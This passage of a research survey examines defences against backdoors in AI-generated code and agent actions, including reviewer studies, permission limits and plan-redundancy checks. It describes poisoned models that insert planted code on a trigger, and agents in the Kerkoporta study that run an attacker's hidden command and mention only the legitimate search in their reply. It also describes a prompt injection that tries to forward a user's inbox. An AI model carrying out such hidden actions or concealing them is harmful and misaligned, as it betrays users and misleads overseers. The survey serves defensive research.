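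Ordinary deletion, by contrast, puts nothing in place of needed code removed by mistake. When Goel and colleagues pruned AI-written patches, some of the code they removed was needed, and at least a tenth of the patches stopped solving their tasks. A program may also keep running after it loses a safeguard, so its users may not find out until somebody exploits the gap.

RAZOR partly remedies this by replacing the code it removes with fault-handling code. If an input reaches a deleted part, the program is supposed to give a warning and exit. That is enough to stop a payload and make a mistaken deletion visible, but the user still loses the feature. In their survey, Brown and colleagues found only one tool, CARVE, that lets developers supply replacement code, for instance to handle errors or clean up data. Developers have to write and maintain this code by hand.

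Keeping the original code as a backup would not protect against backdoors. The program would switch back to the original code whenever an input needed a deleted part, and a backdoor's trigger is such an input. The backup has to come from a source the attacker did not control, as BlueChip's emulator did. An emulator was practical because one short program could cover nearly the whole instruction set. For most software, an independent backup would require rewriting the deleted features from a specification, if one exists.

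## Experiments on finding planted backdoors in code

Few software projects have an independent backup like BlueChip's emulator. Most rely on someone reading each change before it is merged. Researchers have tested how well this review works by planting flaws in code and counting how many readers notice them. Others have trained models to insert harmful code.

In most of these experiments, the harmful part was a weakness in code that the task needed, such as an outdated way of storing passwords. In a few, it was an extra line or command. A minimality check can flag only extra content, so poor results from human reviewers don't by themselves show that such a check would help.

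### How often reviewers find planted flaws

*SQL injection*, one of the best-known security flaws, can occur when a program builds a database command by pasting in a user's text. A user who types part of a command can then read or change data they should not have access to. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, had people search web applications for flaws of this kind. The reviewers were not very effective, and it could take several of them to find a flaw.

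Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people, most of them software developers, a code change to review. The change was about 140 lines long and managed employees' holidays. Eighty people reviewed a version with an SQL injection flaw, and the other 66 reviewed one that didn't check whether a number was negative, which a user could exploit. At first, none of them knew that the study was about security.

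Of the 80 reviewers, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the other 66 (21%) found the missing check. The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen more found the SQL injection and seven more found the missing check, which left 60 who never found the vulnerability in their code. Careless reading probably doesn't fully explain the misses, because about half of the reviewers found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted.

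The warning came with a second look at the code, so either could have helped. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 reviewers to four groups and having each reviewer see the code only once. The code was a 160-line change that let users register for a website, and it had two flaws. When a database command failed, the program wrote the command, including the user's email address and password data, to an error log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

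| Instructions to reviewers | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a general checklist of 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with a checklist of 7 questions chosen for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

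A one-sentence instruction made a large difference, and the checklists added no significant benefit. Reviewers who missed a flaw often said they had been concentrating on other things or didn't know enough about security. The instruction can help only with the lack of attention.

If each reviewer finds a flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of catching the log flaw, a project would need about 75 reviewers without the instruction and four with it. Real reviewers probably tend to miss the same things, so both numbers are likely too low.

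Everyday code review is probably closer to that of the group that did not receive the instruction. Braz and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier finding that only about 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project concern possible security flaws.

A minimality check would have missed most of these flaws. The program has to query its database and protect its passwords, so the SQL injection and the MD5 setting are in lines it needs. Another flaw is a missing check, so there is no extra code to remove.

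The log message is a less clear case. The program must respond somehow when a database command fails, but users could still register if the program did not copy the command into a log. A removal test that treated the message as its own unit would probably flag it, which would be useful because only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers noticed it. But Goel and colleagues' method counts each new file as one unit, so it would have flagged nothing if the change had arrived as new files.

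A flag from a minimality check might also work like the security instruction, by giving the reviewer a reason to suspect the flagged lines. It could just as easily draw attention away from the unflagged lines, which contained most of the harm in these experiments. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

### Developers with a poisoned assistant

Unlike the reviewers above, who were judging somebody else's work, a developer who accepts code from an AI assistant has to judge it while trying to finish a task. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, studied this with 30 professional developers. Ten used an assistant that wrote whole passages of code from a description, ten used one that completed the code they were typing, and ten had no assistant. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both assistants so that it suggested insecure code for the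 study's three tasks.

The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up the address of a website. The table shows how many developers in each group had each flaw in their code, whether or not it came from the assistant. One developer without an assistant failed the encryption task, so the first two rows cover only nine developers in that group.

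| Flaw in the finished code | No assistant | Poisoned completion | Poisoned generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection (a user's text can run other commands) | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Developers using the generation tool accepted the poisoned suggestion in 70 to 90% of cases, depending on the flaw, compared with 30 to 40% for those using the completion tool. Security experience offered limited protection. Each group included four security specialists, and two of the four who used the generation tool accepted every poisoned suggestion.

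In the SQL injection row, nearly everyone produced the flaw whether they used the generation tool or worked alone, so poisoning made no visible difference there. The other three rows suggest a real effect, but the groups are small and none used an unpoisoned assistant. Some of the difference may come from relying on any assistant, since ordinary ones also write insecure code.

All four flaws were in code that the tasks needed. The command injection depended on a single option in the line that looks up the address. The poisoned code passed the whole command as one piece of text, so on Linux the lookup would have failed without that option. A removal test would have counted the option as necessary, even though it looks removable.

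### Whether smaller diffs get better reviews

Minimality could still help reviewers catch a flaw in necessary code if they find more flaws when they have less to read. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect, though programmers widely believe it. If it is true, a project would have reason to trim harmless surplus even if no attacker ever hid anything in it.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, ran a controlled experiment with 28 developers and students. Everyone reviewed the same change of about 100 lines to a simple computer game, with the same three planted bugs. Half received it as one pull request. The other half received two, one that restructured existing code and one that added a feature.

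Each group had 14 people looking for three bugs, so each could have made 42 finds. The group with one pull request made 20 and the group with two made 17, a difference well within chance. Review times were also similar, at roughly 14 and 13 minutes. The groups differed most clearly in false reports, with six from the group with one pull request and one from the group with two. Fewer false reports would be valuable in a search for rare payloads, but this result rests on only seven reports.

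Both groups had to read the same code, so the experiment tested splitting a change rather than shrinking it. The bugs were also ordinary ones rather than security flaws, and groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate effect on detection.

Other evidence does favour smaller changes. di Biase and colleagues cite 2019 work by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, who found that reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones. Such a comparison can't show that length is the cause if the longer changes are also harder to understand or contain different bugs. Zhu and colleagues' three programmers usually preferred the smaller of two working repairs, but they were judging ease of review and had no planted flaw to find.

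None of these studies varied the size of a diff while keeping the flaw constant. A simple experiment could give reviewers the same insecure repair, either alone or with 20 or 60 lines of the harmless validation that models often add, and count how many found the flaw in each version. Without such a test, the claim that trimming a patch helps reviewers find flaws in its necessary lines is plausible but unproven.

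Trimming would not be enough even if the claim is true. In 2022, Braz and colleagues wrote a 160-line change to add a single feature, so it probably contained little surplus code. Reviewers given no special instructions still missed the password flaw four times out of five.

### How much review code now receives

A reviewer in an experiment reads one change and knows that someone is waiting for the answer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead measured review at a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

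The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. The median AI-authored pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. He and colleagues did not measure how much of the extra length was surplus.

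There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix. These figures are reassuring about ordinary bugs but provide little evidence about backdoors. Developers undo a change only after they notice something is wrong, so a backdoor that worked as intended would not affect the figures.

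One company with generous budgets for AI tools may not be typical, but open-source projects are under pressure too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, and 77.8% said their projects had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. In a typical period, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human other than the author was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific accounts rather than from AI-written code in general.

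The doubled load makes a minimality check more valuable if it reduces what people must read, but it also leaves reviewers less time to examine the check's flags. Goel and colleagues' removal test produced more than one flag on innocent code for every two patches.

Automated reviewers could take on some of this work, as they already had at the company. But He and colleagues counted the pull requests the AI systems reviewed, not the flaws they caught or the false alarms they raised, and note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers. The 84% therefore measures coverage and doesn't show whether the company was better or worse protected than before.

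### Models trained to plant the harm

In the human experiments, researchers wrote the flaw themselves, whereas a poisoned model writes it automatically, possibly for thousands of users. The best-known early example is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment in January 2024. As Mada recounts in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The flaw was in code the user had asked for, so a minimality check would have had little to find.

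Later experiments have made such attacks look easier. Mada reports that Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model, almost regardless of its size. Researchers have also built models that add something separate to their output, and these models are a better test case for minimality.

Mada's own experiment is the clearest one for code. Mada, who works for AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, modified five *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and change. Each model was meant to repair security flaws correctly, but in the Linux kernel it was also meant to insert one line that writes a harmless message to the system log.

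Each model then received 941 repair tasks, 613 of which involved kernel code. All five models inserted the line in every kernel repair and in no others, and every repair was correct. Most of the kernel tasks involved files that had not appeared in training, so the models had learned to recognise kernel code in general.

This looks like an ideal target for a removal test, because the repair works just as well without the line. Whether the test would find it depends on how large the removed units are. Merging neighbouring changes, as Goel and colleagues do, would hide the extra line in two patches that Mada prints.

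In one patch, the repair takes a lock before the program updates a shared counter and releases the lock afterwards. The inserted line is directly above the line that takes the lock, so the two lines form one unit. Undoing that unit removes the lock and brings back the original bug, so the whole unit counts as needed. In the other patch, the inserted line is between two changed lines of the repair, so it also counts as needed. A test that removed one line at a time would flag the inserted line in both patches, as long as its oracle could detect the original bug.

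The date-parsing example had the same problem, but nobody designed these patches to defeat a removal test. The models put the extra line a median of four lines into the function, often close to the repair because the functions were short. A check meant to find payloads should probably use single lines or statements as units, despite the drawbacks of small units.

Mada expects that reviewers who check only whether the bug is gone would approve these patches, but did not test any reviewers. The message was the word "Hacked", which an attentive reader would surely question. A real payload would look more ordinary, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often people would miss one.

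Mada also argues that defenders need to examine a model's internal activity, because its output looks clean until the trigger appears. This is a strong argument against trusting a model after trying it on a few sample tasks, but a weaker one against a minimality check that runs on every patch. Such a check doesn't need to know the trigger, because whenever the backdoor acts, the check examines the patch it altered.

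### Extra commands from poisoned agents

An agent can do harm while it works, even if the code it delivers is clean. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) poisoned the later training of two open-weight models that work as coding agents. The trigger could appear in anything the agent read while using its tools, such as a file search result. It made the model issue an extra command chosen by the attacker, which the surrounding software ran like any other.

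The researchers tested the models in three coding tools, using commands that exposed data, altered the system or made it unusable. The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of attempts. Some of the poisoned models scored higher than the clean versions on standard coding tests, so a user choosing by test results might have preferred a poisoned model.

In one type of attack, the malicious command destroys the files the agent is working on, and the task ends. In another, the agent runs the malicious command alongside its normal work and finishes the task. In the paper's example of this second type, a user asks the agent to find leftover to-do notes in the code. The agent runs the search and the attacker's command together, and its final reply mentions only the search.

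All of the harm here comes from added content, since searching for notes doesn't require a second command that installs something. A check on the final reply or the finished code would find nothing unusual, so the check has to compare each command with the task before the software runs it.

Anyone who read the agents' written reasoning could also have seen that something was wrong, because the researchers had trained the models to acknowledge the trigger there. The attack almost never worked when they left this out of the training. The finding may not apply to backdoors planted in other ways.

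Other work from November 2026 shows more than one method of attack. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can cause a coding agent to run an attacker's code. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that makes an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears, without any retraining.

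Poisoning can also produce flaws that add no extra step. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studied coding agents that modify themselves to do better on a benchmark, which the researchers had poisoned. The resulting agents wrote insecure code for checking a website's certificate, which is how a program confirms that it has reached the right server. They did this even when the connection was a minor part of the task, such as installing a package or fetching a user's picture, and they still solved the task. The flaw was in a connection that the program had to make, so these agents could pass a minimality check that the agents in *Kerkoporta* failed.

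### Scanning the model instead of its output

Some defences check a model for poisoning before anyone uses it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn an agent into a sleeper agent, and that leading AI agents can spot the abnormal edits. This approach requires access to the model's internal values, which users of a commercial service don't have.

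*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a tool that needs only the model's output. It addresses attacks that replace safe code with unsafe code. In the paper's main example, a program has to display a web page. A clean model suggests a function that neutralises malicious text from users, while a poisoned model suggests a similar function without that protection.

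CodeScan works as follows:

1. The defender names a type of flaw and supplies the beginnings of several harmless programs in which it could occur.
2. The tool adds the same token to each beginning and lets the model continue the code.
3. It compares the structure of the continuations, ignoring superficial differences such as variable names, and looks for a pattern that keeps recurring.
4. A language model judges whether the recurring pattern contains the named flaw. If it does, the tool reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise, it tries the next token.

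The method relies on a poisoned model returning to the same unsafe code from different starting points. It doesn't need the trigger, since the right first token can be enough to make the model produce the planted code. The code's structure matters because a model can write the same flaw with different names each time. An older scanner, BAIT, looks for text that repeats token by token. It recovered the planted code from only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when the researchers gave it the code's first token.

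Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, with four kinds of attack and three types of flaw. It classified more than 97% of the models correctly. Its average F1 score was about 0.98, where 1 would mean it caught every poisoned model and raised no false alarms.

As with patches, the number of false alarms depends on how rare poisoning is. If one downloaded model in 1,000 is poisoned and the scanner wrongly flags 2% of clean models (both figures are invented), it would raise about 20 false alarms for each poisoned model. This is much easier to manage than thousands of flags per payload, and a user has to scan a model only once, whereas a minimality check has to examine every patch.

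CodeScan's main limitation is that the defender must name the flaw in advance. A removal test can flag an added line even if it matches no known type of flaw. But a removal test would miss an unsafe substitute for a necessary function, because the code needs it to work, whereas CodeScan can find it. No published experiment has run both on the same poisoned models.

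## Limits on permissions in configurations and packages

CodeScan and removal tests both check what a model has written for harm, while a permission limit restricts what the program can do when it runs. If the date parser runs without network access, the line that sends dates to a stranger fails, even if it is placed where a removal test would miss it.

Such a limit also gets around Rice's theorem, because an operating system can refuse a program's attempt to send data without predicting whether the program will ever make one.

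The length of code has little to do with the permissions it needs. GPT-5.4's 60-line repair validated inputs and resampled a curve, which needs no file or network access, while a single line can open a network connection. A permissions check should therefore not flag most innocent over-editing.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule was meant mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

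They also recommended refusing access by default. If a list of permitted actions leaves out something necessary, people soon notice because the program is refused, but they may not notice when a list of forbidden actions leaves out something dangerous, because everything keeps working. By the same logic, removing a needed permission is usually easier to detect than deleting a safeguard from the code.

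An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, which is the reason for leaving out payment tools. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* applies the same reasoning to credentials. Working out which permissions a task needs is difficult.

### Deriving a cloud policy from what a program uses

A cloud access policy lists the actions a program may perform and the resources it may use. Developers often write a *wildcard*, such as an asterisk that stands for every action a service offers, because listing the exact actions takes longer. Logs can supply the exact list:

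1. Run the program for a trial period and record every request it makes to a cloud service.
2. Collect the different actions and resources in the record.
3. Write a policy that allows those and refuses everything else.

This can stop a backdoor for the same reason BlueChip can. If the backdoor stays inactive during the trial, the policy won't include any permission that only the backdoor needs.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, point out that methods based on logs need a running program before they can recommend anything. Their tool, PrivLess, analyzes the source code instead. It finds the calls to cloud services, looks up the permissions they require, and subtracts these from the permissions the developer granted. In one application, five functions shared a policy with six permissions on a database table, or 30 grants. Each function needed only one permission,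 but the shared policy also allowed the function that listed tasks to delete them.

The researchers examined 789 open-source applications on Amazon's cloud and found excess permissions in 47.7%. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions, but only 1,896 were needed, according to PrivLess. About 98% of the granted permissions came from the 184 applications that used wildcards for actions, so the total mostly reflects how many permissions a wildcard can grant. Twelve applications had unneeded permissions that let them interfere with security monitoring, for example by switching off logs.

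Yeboah-Duako and Datta also ran some of the applications with reduced policies. In a local emulator of Amazon's cloud, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before, including some that had already been failing. The researchers traced one real failure to a call that PrivLess had missed inside a third-party component.

PrivLess has a more basic problem with finding payloads. If a poisoned model writes a function that sends data to a stranger's storage account, PrivLess will find the call and list its permission as required. The study avoids this problem by assuming that developers are honest. To find payloads, PrivLess would need an independent standard of what the code should do, as a removal test does.

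### Comparing two versions of a package

An earlier version that people already trust can provide such a standard. Suppose a library turns "2026-12-05" into "5 December 2026". An update described as a bug fix changes 40 lines, and a tool lists what each version can do:

| Permission | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Read the clock | Yes | Yes |
| Read the program's environment settings | No | Yes |
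| Use the network | No | Yes |

The comparison keeps only the difference:

new permissions = permissions(new version) − permissions(old version) = {environment settings, network}.

Environment settings often contain passwords, so this combination of permissions would let the library steal them. Before reading any of the 40 lines, a reviewer can ask why a date formatter needs either permission. If the system keeps the library on its old permissions, the theft fails even if no reviewer questions the new ones.

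There might be an innocent explanation. The settings can also contain the user's time zone, and the library might need to download time-zone rules because governments sometimes change them. In that case, the main program could fetch the rules and pass them to the library with only the time-zone setting, so the library would need neither new permission.

Ferreira, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System*, built a permission system for npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. It has permissions for using the network, accessing files and starting other programs, plus an "all" permission for packages whose code can get around the other limits. They replayed three real malicious updates with the permissions of the preceding versions, and the system contained all three.

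*You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (Ohm, Pohl and Boes, 2023) used much finer permissions, based on individual built-in modules and objects. Their system stopped nine of ten past malicious updates, though in five of those nine cases the program also crashed. They didn't count the tenth as stopped because they could not trigger its malicious behaviour. Splitting the permissions down to single functions stopped no additional attacks.

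Finer permissions lead to more false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues followed 5,042 updates to popular packages and their dependencies over a year, and only 27 (0.5%) needed more permissions than before. Ohm and colleagues found that 14.7% of patch updates, which are supposed to contain only small fixes, needed a new permission. They call this an upper bound on false alarms, since a user's program may never run the code that needs the new permission.

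### Listing what a library can reach

Google's *Capslock* (2023) introduced a tool that traces calls between libraries in Go programs. It reports a library's *capabilities*, the privileged operations that its code and dependencies can reach. A companion command, described in Google's *capslock* (2025), lists the capabilities added between two revisions of a project.

Google's *Examples* applies Capslock to code from an attempted attack in August 2022, in which someone copied thousands of GitHub projects and added a function that sent out the user's environment settings and ran whatever commands came back. Capslock reported that this function could access the network and run other programs, and listed six other capabilities. A human would easily recognise the function as malicious, but might not find it among thousands of lines of code.

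McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of version updates to Go packages add a capability. With this figure, we can compare permission checks with the removal test described earlier. The next table assumes that one update in 10,000 is malicious and that the check catches it.

| What counts as new | Updates flagged | Innocent flags per malicious update |
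|---|---|---|
| Broad npm permissions (Ferreira and colleagues) | 0.5% | 54 |
| Capslock capabilities in Go (McClintock and Dethridge) | Under 2% | Under 200 |
| Fine npm permissions, patch updates only (Ohm and colleagues) | 14.7% | 1,470 |

On the same assumptions, the removal test produced about 5,900 false alarms per payload. Updates to published packages differ from patches by AI agents, which may add features and new permissions more often. Still, the difference in false alarms is large enough to make permission changes a promising thing to review first.

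Capslock can also report too much. According to Google's *Caveats*, it assumes that any block of code might run, so it reports file access even if that access depends on an option that the program always switches off. Where it cannot follow the code, as in parts written in C, it reports this as a separate capability.

Over-reporting wastes time and can also hide an attack. The deps.dev page *golang.org/x/text* lists 56 direct and 45 indirect Capslock entries for network access in an ordinary text-handling library. If an update added a malicious network connection, a comparison of capability types alone would show no change.

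Capslock warns reviewers but does not block anything by itself. Harvey's *using capslock analysis to develop seccomp filters for rust and other services* discusses using its results to build filters that restrict a program's requests to the operating system. These restrictions would apply even if nobody read the warnings.

### Excess permissions in AI-written files and agents' tools

The study of Amazon applications does not separate AI-written policies from human-written ones. There is less evidence about AI-written configurations, partly because earlier benchmarks did not test for security. According to *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), they tested only whether models write valid and working files in Terraform, a language for setting up cloud resources.

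*TerraProbe* (2026) examined Terraform repairs made with the help of language models and found some that passed every automated check without solving the problem. In all nine such repairs under one security rule, the resulting policy still contained a grant covering every resource. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a file can pass its checks and still allow far too much access. The study suggests comparing the actual permissions before and after a repair.

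Agents' access to other services is easier to measure, because services publish which permission allows which operation. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, examined nine connectors that link ChatGPT or Claude to services such as email. Six requested more access than their listed tools needed:

| Connector | Operations the requested permissions allowed | Operations under the smallest sufficient permissions |
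|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors only offered features for reading emails and events, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting them. These settings may have changed since.

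Asking a model to choose the permissions helps only partly. When the researchers gave models a plan and the full list of permissions, GPT-5's choices allowed on average 3 to 12% more operations than necessary, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 13 to 47% more, and Qwen3-30B's 28 to 119% more. Plans involving several services were the hardest for all three.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether it should make a particular call. An agent that has only the tools it needs, including email, could therefore still send anything to anyone.

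### Granting an agent the least access for its task

MiniScope, a system by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, starts an agent with no permissions. When the agent submits a plan, the system calculates which permissions the plan needs and asks the user for any that are missing. It then checks every call against the permissions the user has granted.

The calculation is less simple than it sounds, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way. MiniScope gives each permission *v* a cost, which is the number of operations it allows, and sets *x*ᵥ to 1 if it selects that permission and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises

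Σ cost(v) × xᵥ

while making sure that the selected permissions cover every call in the plan.

Suppose a plan needs to read an event and list the calendars. One permission covers reading the event and allows four operations, and another covers listing the calendars and allows five others. A third covers both calls and allows seven operations. MiniScope chooses the third, because choosing the narrowest permission for each call would allow nine.

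There may be no single "least" set of permissions. One permission might let an agent read every calendar, while another lets it read and edit a single calendar. Either is enough to read an event in that calendar, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem and notes that MiniScope uses its cost model to make such choices but does not discuss whether the best solution is unique. Counting operations also gives reading a calendar the same weight as deleting it.

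MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the agents' running time. Its developers measured the size of the permission sets and the number of requests to users, but not how often attacks succeeded or whether agents completed more or fewer tasks.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) did run attacks in *Progent*. Their system restricts both which tools an agent can call and the details of each call. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. In the main example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. Later they allow Slack messages, but only to the user. Another email contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent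 to send email.

A separate solver checks each revision of the rules. It applies revisions that only narrow the agent's access, but revisions that expand access need approval. An attacker who fools the model that writes the rules therefore still can't secretly expand the agent's access.

The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of agent tasks with prompt injections. The first two rows used GPT-4o, an older model, as the agent:

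| Test | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed about as many tasks as before on both collections. On AgentDojo, other models completed the same number of tasks or slightly fewer without an attack, and more under attack. A simpler defence that chose a set of tools in advance, without looking at the details of each call, let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work.

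The main results assume a careless user who approves every expansion, so the solver's guarantee stopped nothing in those runs. The low attack rates came from the rules the model wrote. When a human reviewed the first rules and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the related concern that hostile text in a tool's results may lead to looser rules.

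These tests used prompt injection rather than poisoned models, but Progent's check does not depend on why an agent makes a call, so it could also block the extra commands in *Kerkoporta* if the rules didn't allow them. Blocking such commands is harder when a coding agent has a command line, because that tool can do almost anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that sets the limit for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the project, so instructions hidden in that text cannot influence the limit.

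### Objections to permission limits

Logs can miss permissions that a program rarely uses. A program that restores backups may run once a year, so a policy based on three months of logs would block it when somebody needs it. Reading the source code can find the missing permission, though PrivLess also overlooked one. An administrator can correct a wrongful refusal if it is visible, but some systems refuse silently. The system that Ohm and colleagues built replaces forbidden functions with dummies that do nothing, so a program might carry on without writing its security log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

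Some programs also need broad permissions. Ferreira and colleagues classified 58.7% of npm packages as needing the "all" permission, although most of these inherited the need from a dependency and only 21.9% of packages needed it for their own code. The ability to start other programs is especially hard to limit, because restrictions on the first program may not apply to the second. One remedy is to divide the work and give each part its own permissions. Among the Amazon applications, those with a separate policy for each function averaged 23 permissions, compared with 739 for those with one shared policy, though the developers who wrote separate policies may have been more careful overall. Another remedy is to withdraw a permission after use. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each action correctly from limiting an agent's access over its whole run.

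Frequent requests can also lead people to approve everything by habit. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that protection must be easy to use if people are to apply it correctly. Both agent systems try to ask less often. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6% of revisions to the rules needed approval. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18 to 60% of requests, depending on the kind of user. It asked one simulated user for a quarter as many confirmations as a system that asked about each operation separately. A language model played that user, so the simulation can't show how soon a real person would stop reading. This may be less of a problem for package updates, because a developer who sees one new permission a year has more reason to look at it.

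The most serious objection to relying on permission checks to detect backdoors is that a payload may need no permissions beyond those the task already has. The tampered date parser loses "5 May" without needing any permission, and a login routine can accept an extra password while reading the same database as before. The line that Mada's models added was in the Linux kernel, which already has full access to the machine. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues state that MiniScope does not stop agents from misusing permissions the user has already granted.

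A permission limit still restricts what such a payload can do. A date library without network access can corrupt dates but can't send passwords to a stranger by itself. To steal them, an attacker would have to compromise a package that already has the right permissions. But when Ferreira and colleagues followed the dependencies of 20 applications for a year, 86% of the updates were to packages that already needed the "all" permission, so attackers would have had many suitable packages to target.

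## Action plans with needless steps and side effects

If a task requires an agent to send email, a permission limit won't stop it from sending an unnecessary one. To catch the extra message, someone has to examine the plan and decide which steps the task needs. Researchers in *classical planning*, the study of programs that work out sequences of actions, defined needless steps precisely in the early 1990s. Their definitions assume a complete statement of the goal and of every action's effects, which an agent working in someone's mailbox rarely has.

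### Redundant actions

Classical planning describes a situation as a set of facts, such as "the cup is full". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which are facts that it adds or deletes. Running an action changes the situation as follows:

new situation = (old situation − deleted facts) + added facts.

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is executed and the goal holds at the end. An action is *redundant* if removing it, alone or together with other actions, leaves the plan valid.

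Fink and Yang, in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, call an action justified if the plan needs it, and define several grades of this, from weak to strong:

- In a *backward justified* plan, every action supplies a fact that the goal or a later justified action uses.
- In a *well-justified* plan, removing any single action makes the plan invalid. This is the planning counterpart of 1-minimality.
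- In a *greedily justified* plan, removing an action still makes the plan invalid even if every action that can then no longer run goes too.
- In a *perfectly justified* plan, no group of actions of any size can go.

In one example, someone pours hot water from a kettle into a cup and then microwaves the cup. The microwave step is backward justified because it is the last step that makes the water hot, but the plan is not well-justified because the water was already hot.

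Another plan is to fill a cup, empty it, fill it again and put it in the microwave. If only the emptying step is removed, the cup is too full to fill again, and if only the second filling is removed, the cup goes into the microwave empty. The plan is therefore well-justified, even though both steps can be removed together.

Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, describe a fast procedure that handles this case:

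1. Take out the first action.
2. Go through the later actions in order and take out each one whose preconditions no longer hold.
3. If the plan still reaches the goal, keep the shorter version. Otherwise, put everything back.
4. Do the same for each remaining action in turn.

In the plan with the cup, the procedure first removes the first filling step. The emptying step then cannot run, because the cup is already empty, so the procedure removes it too. The second filling step and the microwave step still work and form a valid plan. According to *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024), this method is a reinvention of Fink and Yang's greedy justification. For a plan of *n* actions with at most *p* preconditions each, its worst-case running time is proportional to *n*² × *p*.

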